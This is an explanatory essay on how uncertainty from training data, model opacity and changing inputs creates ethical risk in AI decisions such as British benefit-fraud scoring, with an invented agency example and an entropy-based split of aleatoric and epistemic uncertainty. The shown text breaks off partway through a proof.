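# Uncertainty in AI decisions: training data, model opacity and changing inputs as sources of ethical risk

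## AI decisions, probabilities and the ways uncertainty causes harm

Banks, hospitals, courts and public agencies use AI systems to score or rank people's cases, or to advise the officials who decide them. These systems estimate, and rarely establish, the facts that matter, such as whether a loan applicant will repay or whether a benefits claim contains a mistake. An estimate can be wrong because of the data behind it, the way the model works or the circumstances in which it is used, and someone may still act on it. The person harmed by a wrong estimate is usually not the person who relied on it, so this uncertainty is an ethical problem as well as a statistical one.

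### From past cases to a decision

Most of these systems learn from examples. The builder collects past cases, each with recorded facts (income, household size, date of the claim) and a label, which is the recorded answer, such as whether a borrower defaulted or a claim contained an overpayment. A training program then adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs closely match the labels. The trained model can then take a new case whose answer is not yet known and produce a score, a number usually read as the probability of the outcome.

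A score affects people only when an organisation acts on it, commonly by setting a threshold and acting only on cases that score above it. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), the British ministry that pays most benefits, uses such a system for requests for advances, which support people until their first Universal Credit payment. According to the official record, DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, the model is trained on the outcomes of earlier requests and outputs the probability that a new one is fraudulent. An employee then approves or declines each high-risk request without seeing its risk rating or knowing that the model selected it. The department also mixes in control cases to guard against bias.

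One test of how far a score can be trusted is calibration, meaning agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a model is calibrated, about 30% of the claims it scores at 30% contain an overpayment. This describes the claims as a group, and the score does not identify which of them contain one. The computer scientists Jennifer Wortman Vaughan and Hanna Wallach make the same point about election forecasts in Data & Society's *The Inescapability of Uncertainty*. An 80% chance of victory means roughly four wins in five elections like this one, if the forecaster's assumptions hold. But the election happens only once, and a defeat would not show that the forecast was wrong.

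Probabilities from two AI models can look alike but mean different things. *On the Meaning of Uncertainty for Ethical AI* (Bird, Williamson and Leonelli, 2023) describes two neural networks with the same structure, fitted in different ways. The first estimates how often cases with identical features fall into each class. The second is fitted starting from a stated set of prior beliefs, and its output represents the modeller's own uncertainty. Bird and colleagues argue that anyone who acts on such a number adopts the modeller's uncertainty and so needs to know what it means. They think many modellers do not know this themselves.

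### An invented benefits agency

A hypothetical agency handles 10,000 benefit claims a year, of which 500 contain an overpayment. It uses a model to choose claims for investigation. The model flags 800 claims, of which 350 contain an overpayment.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overpayment | 350 | 150 | 500 |
| Correct claim | 450 | 9,050 | 9,500 |
| Total | 800 | 9,200 | 10,000 |

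The 450 correct claims that the model flags are false positives, and the agency wrongly investigates the people who made them. The 150 overpayments that the model does not flag are false negatives, and the agency misses them. Accuracy is the share of all cases that the model classifies correctly, here 350 plus 9,050 out of 10,000, or 94%.

Suppose a model that flags overpayments is 94% accurate on 10,000 claims, 500 of which were overpaid. Flagging nobody would be 95% accurate, because it would get all 9,500 correct claims right and accuracy treats both kinds of error as equally bad. Compared with flagging nobody, the model catches 350 overpayments but puts 450 people through a needless investigation, so it gets 100 more cases wrong. An agency would still prefer the model if it considered a missed overpayment at least 1.3 times as bad as a wrongful investigation (450 divided by 350). *Speculations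 on Uncertainty and Humane Algorithms* (Gray, 2024) gives an example where the two errors differ much more in harm. When a tool predicts suicide attempts, false alarms may be annoying, but a single miss is likely to be catastrophic.

The share of flags that are right is more useful to an investigator opening a file. Here it is 350 out of 800, or 44%, so more than half of the people under investigation have correct claims. The model is still far better than chance, since only 5% of claims picked at random would contain an overpayment. Any description of the model should include both facts. DWP reports that its advances model is about three times as effective at identifying fraud risk as a control sample, but that ratio doesn't show how reliable a flag is. A flag would be right 3% of the time if the rate in the control sample were 1%, and 60% of the time if it were 20%.

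We know that the invented agency made 500 overpayments only because the example stipulates it. A real agency finds out about false negatives only if it checks claims that the model let through. DWP does this for advances by sending staff a random sample of the requests that the model rated low-risk.

The example is formally harsher than British practice in one respect. In an October 2026 answer recorded in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), the department said it does not use AI or machine learning models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". The word "directly" matters because the advances model does send requests to staff for a check before payment. The department is also testing a model that helps choose existing Universal Credit claims for review, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*. Researchers at the Administrative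 Fairness Lab report that 21% of such reviews find a payment error, so a flag that is right 44% of the time is not unusually inaccurate.

### Where the uncertainty comes from

Some of the uncertainty comes from the records. A model is trained as if its labels were the truth about past cases, but they record only what somebody noticed and wrote down. If the invented agency never examined a claim, an overpayment in it may sit in the file as a correct claim. If earlier investigators looked harder at one kind of claimant, they found more overpayments among them, and the model will learn that such people are risky. DWP's fairness assessment of its advances model, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), counts a referral as correct when an employee refused the payment. That is a sensible working definition, but it counts a mistaken refusal as a success for the model.

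A model is opaque when the people who use it, check it or are affected by it cannot find out why it gives an output. Lundgren (2021), in *Ethical machine decisions and the input-selection problem*, separates two causes of opacity. The model's internals may be unknown, or they may be visible but impossible for anyone to understand. Secrecy alone can cause the first. Trendall (2026), in *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, counted 17 redacted fields in the official record of the DWP's advances model, and reports that the department fears the details would help fraudsters. The second is common in machine learning, where the training process produces the rules instead of a programmer. In either case, an investigator cannot tell whether a flag rests on a real sign of overpayment or on an accident of the data.

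The third source is the difference between the conditions in which a tool is tested and those in which it is used. Inputs vary in quality, and Gray points out that a form may require a precise number when an honest person could only give a range, such as a cough that has lasted "at least three weeks but no more than two months". Conditions also change. The Guardian's *DWP algorithm wrongly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024) reported that 64% of high-risk flags were right when DWP piloted a tool for housing benefit. In the next three years of use, the figure was 37%, 34% and 37%. The pilot may have drawn on unusual claims, or the claims may have changed afterwards; the percentages alone don't show which. The National Audit Office's *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce Child Benefit fraud* describes a clearer case. HMRC, the British tax authority,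 matched travel records against Child Benefit claims to find people who had left the country. It dropped an early check of payroll data between the pilot and the first rollout, and more than 8,000 eligible claimants had their payments suspended without warning. Neither tool was a learned model, but learned models can fail in the same way.

### When uncertainty wrongs someone

Definitions of ethical risk often start from harm. The British Standards Institute, for instance, defines it as the probability of ethical harm, given how often and how severely people are exposed to a hazard. Douglas, Lacey and Howard (2025), in *Ethical risk for AI*, object that harm and wrong don't always occur together. Someone who drives recklessly and hits nobody, for example, may have done wrong without doing harm. They define ethical risk as the possibility that one party connected with an AI system fails to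 meet an ethical responsibility to another. For decisions about individual cases, it is easier to apply a narrower definition, in which ethical risk is the chance that a decision wrongs someone through error, unfair distribution of errors, arbitrariness or the lack of any way to contest it.

Error is the first way uncertainty causes harm, because somebody has to bear it. In the invented agency, 450 people are affected, and how much it matters to them depends on what a flag triggers. DWP puts the median delay at one day for advances that the model flagged and an employee then approved. The Child Benefit claimants, by contrast, lost their income until they could prove their case. Douglas and colleagues stress that people exposed to such a risk often neither decide about it nor gain from it, and so depend on the decision-maker. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has proposed a demanding test,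 quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*: exposing a person to a risk is acceptable only as part of an equitable system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. A claimant might well accept a small chance of a needless check in return for a fund that pays out reliably, but it is harder to see why she should if the checks keep falling on people like her.

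Wrong flags can fall more heavily on one group even when a flag is equally reliable for everyone. Suppose half of the invented agency's claims come from people with irregular earnings, and that this half contains 400 of the 500 overpayments. Suppose also that the model flags 640 claims in that half and 160 in the other, and that 44% of its flags are right in each. It then wrongly flags 360 of the 4,600 correct claims from people with irregular earnings (nearly 8%), compared with 90 of the 4,900 in the other half (under 2%). Vaughan and Wallach describe the same conflict in a system that American courts use to predict reoffending. Its designers wanted a given risk level to mean the same probability for black and white defendants. But black defendants who did not reoffend were twice as likely as comparable white defendants to get a medium or high rating. When the underlying rates differ between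 groups, an imperfect model generally cannot be fair in both senses, with equally reliable predictions and equal rates of wrong flags.

DWP found that its advances model was 2.8 times as likely to refer claimants aged 55 to 65 as those aged 35 to 44, but the older group's referrals were only 0.58 times as likely to be correct. An older claimant was therefore more than 2.8 times as likely to be referred by mistake. The department saw "minimal concerns of discrimination", kept the model running and committed to retraining it. Age was the only legally protected characteristic DWP could test, because it held too little data on the others.

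Arbitrariness is harder to see in a table. Gray notes that different samples from the same population can produce models with significantly different results, none of them necessarily more correct than another. If the invented agency had trained its model on a slightly different batch of old claims, it might have flagged a different 800 people with the same overall accuracy. Whether a particular person was investigated would then depend partly on the luck of the sample.

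She may also have no way to ask. Lundgren observes that a person must understand a legal decision to appeal it, and Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project, a British charity, told Trendall that people first need to know that a tool played a part. DWP says that a human makes every payment decision on advances and that claimants can appeal it in the ordinary way, though there is no separate process for challenging the model. Such an appeal can correct a refusal, but it does less for someone who wants to know why she came under suspicion. Even the 350 people whom the invented agency flagged correctly could make that complaint.

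### Uncertainty about facts and about principles

The uncertainties discussed so far are about facts, such as whether a claim contains an overpayment, how often flags are wrong, and whether next year's claims will resemble last year's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines "moral uncertainty" as uncertainty about fundamental moral principles, as opposed to morally relevant empirical facts. An official who doubts whether it is ever right to investigate someone based on other people's past behaviour is morally uncertain, and another 10,000 labelled claims would not resolve that doubt.

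Factual uncertainty is distinct from moral uncertainty, but it still raises moral questions. Lundgren argues against what he calls the standard approach, which is to work out the right action for idealised cases where all the facts are known and leave uncertainty to a theory of rational choice. In his example, how fast a self-driving car ought to go depends on how sure its makers must be that it will recognise a pedestrian, and facts about its sensors can't settle how sure they must be. He adds that a machine with a perfect moral theory would still go wrong if it lacked a relevant input. Two claims may look identical in every field the agency records but differ in the one fact that ought to decide between them, such as an employer's reporting error.

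A well-known case from Frank Jackson, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, shows how much uncertainty can change the right decision. A doctor can choose among three drugs for a patient with a minor skin complaint. The first will relieve it. Of the other two, one will cure it completely and the other will kill the patient, but the doctor cannot tell which is which. She ought to prescribe the first, although it is certain not to be the best of the three. The invented agency is in a similar position with a flag that is right 44% of the time. A full investigation is best if the claim has an overpayment, and leaving the person alone is best if the claim is correct. A short letter asking for a missing payslip is second best in either case, but it may be what the agency ought to send.

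## Classifying uncertainty by its source and by the wrong it can do

A letter asking for a missing payslip helps if that payslip is the reason for doubt. It doesn't help if the model learned from files in which investigators had overlooked half the overpayments, or if the earnings rules changed last month. People need to know where a system's uncertainty comes from to reduce it, and what it could do to the claimant to judge whether it matters. Ethicists, engineers and statisticians have each drawn up useful but incomplete lists for this purpose.

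### Six ethical concerns

Mittelstadt, Allo and colleagues (2016), in *The ethics of algorithms*, sorted the debate about algorithms into six concerns. An algorithm, on their account, turns data into evidence for a conclusion, and that evidence then leads to an action. Three of the concerns are about the evidence:

- Evidence is inconclusive when it shows only a probability or a correlation. The invented agency's flags are right 44% of the time, so a flag alone may not justify what the agency does next.
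- Evidence is inscrutable when nobody can follow how the data led to the conclusion, whether because of secrecy or complexity.
- Evidence is misguided when the data behind it are faulty. The Council of Europe's *Common ethical challenges in AI* cites the old principle of "garbage in, garbage out".

Two more, unfair outcomes and transformative effects, concern the action. Unfair outcomes discriminate, and they can occur even when the evidence is equally good for everyone, as with the agency's claimants who have irregular earnings. Transformative effects change how far people can decide for themselves and how much others know about them. For example, a benefits model's assessment of a claimant depends partly on what similar claimants did, so she cannot avoid being profiled just by keeping her own details private.

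The last concern, traceability, is the difficulty of finding out what caused a harm and who should answer for it. It applies to both evidence and action. After a needless investigation, the investigator can blame the flag, the agency can blame its supplier, and the supplier can blame the agency's old records.

Tsamados, Aggarwal and colleagues updated the map in 2021 in *The Ethics of Algorithms*. They searched for work published between November 2016 and March 2020, found 4,891 papers and kept 118 after review. They kept the six concerns but revised the material under them. The update has much more on remedies, such as audits and standard documentation for datasets. It sets out four definitions of fairness, which generally conflict with one another. Under traceability it adds "agency laundering", in which an organisation distances itself from a wrong by blaming the algorithm. Tsamados and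 colleagues conclude that the original map is still valid, except that it omits the use of algorithms for socially good ends.

That test was fairly easy, because two people worked on both the map and the update, and the test involved only sorting papers under the map's headings. It shows that the headings suit a literature, but not whether they would help an inspector find faults in a working system. One way to approach that question is to look for the three sources of uncertainty among the headings.

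Flawed training data belong under misguided evidence, and opacity belongs under inscrutable evidence. Changing conditions have no heading of their own, but in the update Tsamados and colleagues treat them as a kind of bias, also under misguided evidence. Their example is an algorithm that a research hospital uses to allocate care. When a rural clinic adopts it, the algorithm makes bad decisions there because they are still based on the hospital's level of resources. Someone working through the map would probably ask, under misguided evidence, whether the training data were sound. But the hospital's data may have been sound, since the fault arises only when the clinic starts using the algorithm.

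The map also lacks a heading for arbitrariness, where an equally accurate model would have picked out a different person. The closest heading is inconclusive evidence, but that concerns how weak the case against someone is, and a case can be weak without depending on which data happened to be sampled. Still, the map separates the wrong from its source, which the technical lists don't do.

### Three layers of error in a traffic-sign reader

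*Towards Identifying and Managing Sources of Uncertainty in AI and Machine Learning* (Kläs, 2018) describes a classification that Kläs and A. M. Vollmer proposed the same year. It is for engineers who need to know how likely a model's output is to be wrong. The running example is software that recognises traffic signs from a car's camera. The classification divides uncertainty into three layers, each added to the one before.

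The innermost layer is model fit. A model only approximates the relation between a picture and a sign, so it makes some mistakes even on clear pictures of the kind it learned from. Developers estimate this uncertainty by counting the model's errors on labelled examples held back from training. The next layer, data quality, covers the extra errors that occur when the picture is dark, blurred or low in resolution. The outermost layer is scope compliance, the likelihood that the model is being used in the setting it was built and tested for. A model tested on German signs is out of scope on American roads. It can also go out of scope in Germany when the signs change, and Germany introduced, changed or withdrew more than 40 signs in 2017.

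The phrase "data quality" can mislead anyone comparing charts because its meaning varies. Here it means the quality of the inputs at the time of use. Tsamados and colleagues use it for the timeliness, completeness and correctness of a dataset, which is closer to the everyday sense. A tick beside "data quality" could mean that somebody checked the old files or that somebody checks each new claim as it comes in, and a system can pass either check and fail the other.

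The layers also apply to the benefits agency. Suppose that 500 of its 800 flags fall on claims with complete earnings records, and that 260 of these are right (52%). The other 300 fall on claims with gaps in the record, and 90 of them are right (30%). The total is still 350 correct flags out of 800, but the overall rate of 44% describes neither group. An investigator who knows whether a claim's record is complete can do better by using the rate for that group. The 48% of flags that fail on complete records come from model fit, and the additional errors on incomplete records come from data quality. Neither rate measures how accurate the flags will be next year, when new earnings rules might take the model out of scope. Fraunhofer IESE, the German software institute that published Kläs's overview, also treats features that lose their relevance as a scope problem. For example, if the agency's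 online form began filling in household size automatically, mistakes in that field would no longer distinguish careless claimants from careful ones.

Two of the three layers therefore deal with changing inputs and conditions, which have no heading in the ethical map. Training data get less attention. Too few examples will worsen the model's fit, and a test sample that doesn't represent the intended setting is a problem of scope, but wrong labels don't clearly fit any layer. If the test data contain the same labelling mistakes as the training data, a model that reproduces those mistakes will score well.

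None of Kläs's layers covers opacity. He mentions that people find it hard to trace how such models process their inputs, but only as a reason for studying uncertainty. The omission makes sense because his layers describe how uncertain a model's answer about the world is, whereas opacity leaves people uncertain about the model. Opacity doesn't in itself make an output more likely to be wrong, and an opaque model can be accurate and well calibrated. Opacity still does harm, however. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) lists unpredictability for users, lower trust, weaker human control, and possible negligence if users could have foreseen that the unpredictability would be dangerous.

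The expected pattern mostly holds, since the ethical map has a place for opacity and only a sub-case for changing conditions, while the engineering scheme does the reverse. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) makes a similar division in its separate lists of risks for research on AI ethics and on AI safety. The ethics list includes opacity about where data and models come from, and the safety list includes noisy inputs and shifts in the data. An organisation that gives the ethics chart to its lawyers and the technical chart to its engineers may get two competent documents but have nobody responsible for how opacity and changing conditions affect each other.

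### Following the data from collection to use

*Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (Gruber, Schenk and colleagues, 2023) approaches uncertainty from a statistician's perspective. In supervised learning, a model learns from labelled past cases, as the agency's model does. Gruber and colleagues start from the premise that people always design data, even if the analyst had no part in it. Survey researchers have long listed the points where error can enter a survey, from the measurement of an answer to the people who never reply. Gruber and colleagues do the same for machine learning, following the data from measurement to use.

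Some relevant facts are missing from the file. Suppose the agency's model gives a group of claims a risk score of 10%. One in five of these claimants has an employer who reports wages late, but the agency doesn't record this late reporting. The true risk is 42% for those claimants and 2% for the others. The score would pass a calibration check because it equals the group's average risk (a fifth of 42% plus four fifths of 2%), but it matches no claimant's risk once the employer is known.

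Other facts enter the file with errors. When one field is badly measured, a model tends to give more weight to related fields that are measured better. If the agency's earnings figures are patchy and its postcodes are exact, the model may rely on postcodes partly in place of earnings. Tsamados and colleagues point out that postcodes can stand in for race. Careless wage records could therefore cause discrimination, even though nobody chose to use race and the earnings field looks harmless.

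Gruber and colleagues show that labelling errors made at the same rate in both directions cancel out only if the two answers are equally common. Suppose that 500 of 10,000 old claims contain an overpayment and that staff mislabel 2% of each kind. They record 190 of the 9,500 correct claims as overpayments and 10 of the 500 overpayments as correct. The files then show 680 overpayments (500 plus 190 minus 10), which is 36% too many. Collecting more files labelled in the same way would not correct this.

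Real disagreement between labellers can be far larger than 2%. Gruber and colleagues cite a comparison in which experts sorted people's descriptions of their jobs into standard occupations. Experts from different institutes agreed on 57% of cases. Experts from the same institute agreed on about 71% or 84%, depending on the institute. Each institute evidently had its own labelling habits, and a model trained on one institute's labels would reproduce those habits when used at another.

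Standard software often drops incomplete records, which is harmless only if, among otherwise similar cases, missing data is unrelated to the outcome. Suppose half of the agency's overpaid claims lack a payslip, compared with a tenth of the correct ones, and that the claims are otherwise alike. Dropping the incomplete files leaves 250 overpayments among 8,800 claims. Overpayments would then make up 2.8% of the claims in the training data, when the true share is 5%.

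The final stage is deployment, when an organisation puts the model to use. The cases it then handles may differ from those it was trained and tested on, which is called distribution shift. Gruber and colleagues give several causes, including a new way of measuring, a real change in how inputs relate to outcomes, and people changing their behaviour because of the predictions. The usual test cannot reveal such a shift because developers randomly split one set of past files into a part for training and a part for testing.

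This list is the most thorough of the three on training data and also covers changing conditions. It leaves out opacity, for much the same reason as the engineering scheme does. Gruber and colleagues also argue that their sources don't divide cleanly into aleatoric uncertainty, which would remain even if the true relation between inputs and outcome were known, and epistemic uncertainty, which comes from not knowing that relation. Their argument is conceptual and relies on derivations and examples. An inspector can use the list to decide where to look, but she has to measure the size of each problem in a particular system.

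### What the model's frame leaves out

All these lists cover only uncertainty that arises after someone has decided what the model is for. The agency's model estimates the chance of an overpayment but not of an underpayment, so a claimant who has been underpaid for two years may get a low score and hear nothing. No error rate or confidence interval for the model would reflect what happened to her.

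Fauriat (2026), in *The frame problem in quantitative practice*, uses the term "ontological uncertainty" for doubt about whether the variables, categories and type of model suit the problem. It is also called Knightian uncertainty, after the economist Frank Knight, who in 1921 distinguished risks that people can measure from uncertainty that they can't. The article's main claim is that factors left out of this frame don't widen the error bars, because they aren't in the calculation. Fauriat's examples include the financial risk models in use before 2008, which produced no scenario in which mortgage pools in different regions failed together. Fauriat discloses that a language model wrote the article's prose, and takes responsibility for the argument, which draws largely on older literature.

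This complaint applies to any model, so it is of limited use for choosing between two of them. Fauriat accepts that no formal method can settle the matter from inside the frame, and recommends habits instead: imagining that the project has already failed and asking why, inviting hostile review, and considering more scenarios. The underpayment case is a little more hopeful than the general argument, because once a welfare adviser mentions underpayments, the agency can start to record and count them, and they become an ordinary statistical problem. A chart can list what the designers knowingly left out and which outsiders had a chance to object, though not what nobody has thought of. The ethical map also touches on this, since one of the failures that Tsamados and colleagues review is not noticing that the best solution may involve no technology.

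The terms for uncertainty have no settled definitions, so a reader of someone else's chart should ask how they are used. *Integral Imprecise Probability Metrics* (2025) treats "Knightian uncertainty" and "unknown unknowns" as other names for epistemic uncertainty in general, some of which more data would remove. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (2016) focuses mainly on unexpected errors caused by systematic bias in the training data, a narrower problem, and proposes a way to search for them. A chart's claim that testers have "addressed unknown unknowns" may refer to this kind of search, which is useful but would not have found the underpaid claimant.

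### Where the sources overlap

A single fault can involve more than one source of uncertainty. For example, opacity often hides a fault in the data. Suppose the model learned from skewed old files to treat irregular earnings as a warning sign. An experienced official might question this if the model were a printed list of points that showed irregular earnings adding 20. But if she sees only a score of 70%, she has no reason to question it, and the fault can survive for years.

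Skewed training data and changed conditions can be hard to tell apart. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* gives the example of a picture classifier that fails on white dogs. If every dog in the training pictures was black and most of the cats were pale, the classifier may call a white dog a cat, and do so with high confidence, since confidence scores are typically a poor guide to errors of this kind. One could say that the training pictures were incomplete or that somebody used the classifier outside its scope. For a benefits model whose training data included no self-employed claimants, the choice of description may decide who pays for the repair. The provider, which built the system, will prefer to say that conditions changed, while the deployer, which uses it, will prefer to say that the data were inadequate.

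Using a model can also create new faults in its data. If the agency investigates only the claims that its model flags, next year's files will contain confirmed overpayments mostly among the kinds of people the model already flags. Retraining on those files would make the model more likely to flag them. Tsamados and colleagues describe a similar feedback loop in the American reoffending tool discussed earlier, which uses information about whether a defendant's friends have criminal records. Harsher sentences for people with convicted friends add more criminal records to the same social groups, and the tool then rates the next defendant from those groups as riskier.

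Because of these overlaps, classifying a fault by who can act on it is more useful than arguing over its proper category. Guan, Dong and Zhao (2022), in *Ethical Risk Factors and Mechanisms in Artificial Intelligence Decision Making*, come close to this view. They coded articles and reports on AI ethics into 126 initial concepts, grouped these, and concluded that the main sources of ethical risk are technological uncertainty, incomplete data and management errors. Coding what people write cannot show how often each source does harm. But management errors deserve the attention, and the other lists have no heading for them. For example, the conditions of use for HMRC's Child Benefit scheme changed because somebody decided to drop the payroll check.

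The table below therefore lists who can act on each source of uncertainty. Inputs and conditions have separate rows because a clerk can correct the record for one claim, but a change in the rules affects every claim at once.

| Source | Question to ask | Typical harm | Who can reduce it | By what means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Do the labels record what really happened, for every kind of claimant? | Staff keep investigating the groups that earlier staff distrusted | Provider, with the deployer's help | Re-examine a random sample of old claims, including some that nobody investigated |
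| Opacity | Can anyone find out why this claim got this score? | The claimant cannot contest the suspicion, and staff cannot spot a bad reason for it | Provider, when choosing the model; deployer, when deciding what to disclose | Prefer a readable model if it is accurate enough; otherwise test how the score responds to changed inputs |
| Inputs at the time of use | Is this claim's record complete and correct? | A blank field or typing error leads to a needless investigation | Deployer and claimant | Check the record before scoring it, and let the claimant correct it |
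| Conditions of use | Do today's claims, rules and procedures match those in the test? | Many people suffer the same error before anyone notices | Deployer, by monitoring; provider, by retraining | Track how often flags prove right, and pause the system if the rate falls |
| The model's frame | Which outcomes, facts or people did the designers leave out? | Harm goes uncounted, as with an unnoticed underpayment | Whoever commissions the system | Consult claimants, advisers and critics before building, and write down the exclusions |

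## Separating chance from missing knowledge

Anyone who finds uncertainty in a system has to decide whether to pay for more information or accept the uncertainty. Suppose the invented benefits agency can afford 1,000 extra investigations to improve its model. If the model does badly on self-employed claimants because the old files include only thirty of them, files from the new investigations will probably help. They won't help if honest and careless claimants fill in the form the same way, because the model then can't tell them apart however many forms it is trained on. In that case the agency should accept the uncertainty and perhaps respond to a flag by sending a letter instead of opening an investigation.

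The shortage of files causes epistemic uncertainty (missing knowledge), and the identical forms cause aleatoric uncertainty (chance). In their widely cited survey, *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) compare a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili might put both at 50%, but a dictionary would resolve only the question about the word. They accept that the difference may not matter to someone who has to decide at once. It matters when the decision can wait or when someone can look up more information, and a benefits agency can usually do either.

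### Why the line moves

"Aleatoric" comes from *alea*, the Latin for rolling dice, but dice are a poor example of pure chance. Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026) point out in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* that a roll is deterministic given enough microscopic information. Someone who knows only that a die is in the air can do no better than one in six for each face, while someone who had measured its position, speed and spin precisely enough could in principle work out the result. Whether the uncertainty comes from chance or missing knowledge therefore depends on which variables the observer measures. Haußmann and colleagues make an exception for quantum events such as radioactive decay, where standard theory allows no hidden detail that would restore certainty.

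The example of late-reporting employers from the previous section is like the die. More files with the same fields won't improve on the score of 10% for that group of claims, but a field for late reporting would split the group into claims with a 42% risk and claims with a 2% risk. Hüllermeier and Waegeman explain that, in general, an extra feature reduces aleatoric uncertainty but tends to increase epistemic uncertainty, because the model has more to learn from the same number of cases.

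In *Aleatory or epistemic?*, the engineers Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it and aleatory (or "aleatoric") if not. This is a realistic account of how people use the words. But it makes the label depend on what the modeller can think of, so an agency that had never thought about employers would attribute the whole 10% to chance. The agency could benefit from doing so, because nobody would expect it to pay to reduce uncertainty that is due to chance.

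### Splitting the uncertainty into two numbers

Researchers often measure both kinds with entropy, which expresses uncertainty in bits. For a yes-or-no outcome with probability p, the entropy is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

For an event with two possible outcomes, entropy is 1 bit when each has a 50% probability, as with a fair coin, about 0.47 bits when the probabilities are 10% and 90%, and zero when the outcome is certain.

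To split the total, the analyst also needs a list of models that the evidence leaves plausible, with a weight for each. If Y is the outcome and M is the true model, the standard formula is

H(Y) = E[H(Y | M)] + I(Y; M)

The total, H(Y), is the entropy of the models' average prediction. The part that counts as aleatoric, E[H(Y | M)], is the entropy one should expect to remain after learning which model is true. The part that counts as epistemic, I(Y; M), is the mutual information between the outcome and the model, which is how much one should expect learning the true model to reduce the entropy.

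Suppose two models are equally plausible, and they give probabilities of 10% and 90% that a particular claim was overpaid. The average is 50%, so the total uncertainty is 1 bit. If the agency found out which model was true, the probability would be either 10% or 90%, and the entropy is 0.47 bits in both cases. So 0.47 bits of the uncertainty are aleatoric and the other 0.53 are epistemic. If both models had given 50%, finding out which was true would not have reduced the uncertainty, and the whole bit would be aleatoric.

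| Probabilities from the two models | Total (bits) | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% and 100% | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 10% and 90% | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 40% and 60% | 1 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| 50% and 50% | 1 | 1 | 0 |

An investigator who sees only the average score sees 50% in every row. *JUCAL* (Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues, 2026) compares the two extremes to a patient consulting several doctors. At one extreme, every doctor is too unsure to make a diagnosis, and at the other, the doctors give contradictory diagnoses, so the patient has good reason to find out who is right.

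Entropy also measures how much the late-reporting field reduces uncertainty. Without the field, each claim in the group carries 0.47 bits of uncertainty. With it, the average falls to 0.31 bits, but for claimants with late-reporting employers it rises to 0.98 bits, because their 42% chance is close to even. Heiss and colleagues similarly warn that extra features reduce aleatoric uncertainty only on average.

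The formula is exact, but only for the listed models and their weights. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) tested how well the formula's epistemic term predicts the uncertainty that unlimited further data would remove, using simulations simple enough to calculate the true answer. The term could be far off, especially when the model had been trained on few cases, which is when an agency would most want to rely on it.

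### Where the definitions conflict

Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, list seven ways researchers define one or both of the terms, and show that several contradict each other. In the top row of the table, only two models remain plausible, one giving 0% and the other 100%. Researchers who define epistemic uncertainty as disagreement between plausible models say it is at its maximum here, while those who define it by the number of models still plausible say it is close to its minimum. A third group defines it by how far a case lies from the training data, and would first ask how many similar claims the agency had seen.

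Researchers also disagree about which errors count as "aleatoric". Suppose overpayments are most common among people with mid-level earnings, but the agency's model can only predict a risk that steadily rises or steadily falls as earnings increase. Training the model on more claims won't remove the resulting errors, so some researchers call them aleatoric. Others call them epistemic because a more flexible model would remove them. Kirchhof and colleagues warn that a practitioner who thinks the errors are irreducible may never try a better model.

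Heiss and colleagues think this critique overstates the conflicts. They would classify both two opposed models and a wide spread of models as "very high epistemic uncertainty", and they doubt that the exact ranking matters much in practice. They add that the dispute over inflexible models disappears when the models are flexible enough, as large neural networks are. This answer is fair for neural networks but weaker for a public agency that has deliberately chosen a short, readable list of points so that staff can check it, because such a model may well be too simple to fit the facts.

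Kirchhof and colleagues also cite an empirical problem. Mucsányi and colleagues estimated aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty with a wide range of methods and found rank correlations between the two of 0.8 to 0.999. The two estimates therefore ranked cases in nearly the same order, so a chart that shows a score for each may present much the same information twice.

Their main argument concerns agents built on large language models, such as chatbots, which can ask questions. A claimant might ask the agency's chatbot whether she will lose money by taking a part-time job. The answer depends on her hours and pay, which she hasn't mentioned. Given only what she has typed, the uncertainty is aleatoric, since no amount of training would tell the chatbot her hours. But the chatbot could ask her, which makes the uncertainty reducible and so epistemic. If it stops asking, the uncertainty becomes aleatoric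 again, at least until it finds another useful question. Kirchhof and colleagues conclude that the two terms don't suit such agents, and that researchers should study how agents detect missing information, ask for it and explain any remaining uncertainty.

In *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2025) start from the same kind of case and keep the word "epistemic". They apply it to any uncertainty that an available experiment can reduce, and they count asking the user a question as an experiment. They criticise an earlier method because it labels a question's ambiguity aleatoric, and hence irreducible, even though its proposed way to reduce that ambiguity is to ask the user. Their account resolves the apparent paradox in the chatbot example, which comes from calling an uncertainty "reducible" without saying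 how it could be reduced. The chatbot's uncertainty about the claimant's hours is reducible only if the chatbot may ask about them.

### A proof with two regions

Young (2026) supports this complaint with a proof in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*. A common definition of epistemic uncertainty is the part that more training data would remove, and Young shows that this definition can contradict the mutual-information formula.

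The proof uses cases from two regions, A and B, and a hidden fact that is either 0 or 1 with equal probability. In region A, every label is a fresh coin toss, unrelated to the hidden fact. In region B, every label equals the hidden fact. All the training cases come from A, and the task is to predict a label in B.

1. The labels in A follow the same pattern whichever value the hidden fact has. Even a million of them leave the label in B at 50%, so the total uncertainty is 1 bit.
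2. Anyone who knew the hidden fact would know the label in B for certain. The aleatoric part is therefore zero, and the formula makes the whole bit epistemic.
3. More cases from A never reduce that bit. By the common definition it is then not epistemic, so it has to be aleatoric, and step 2 has ruled that out.
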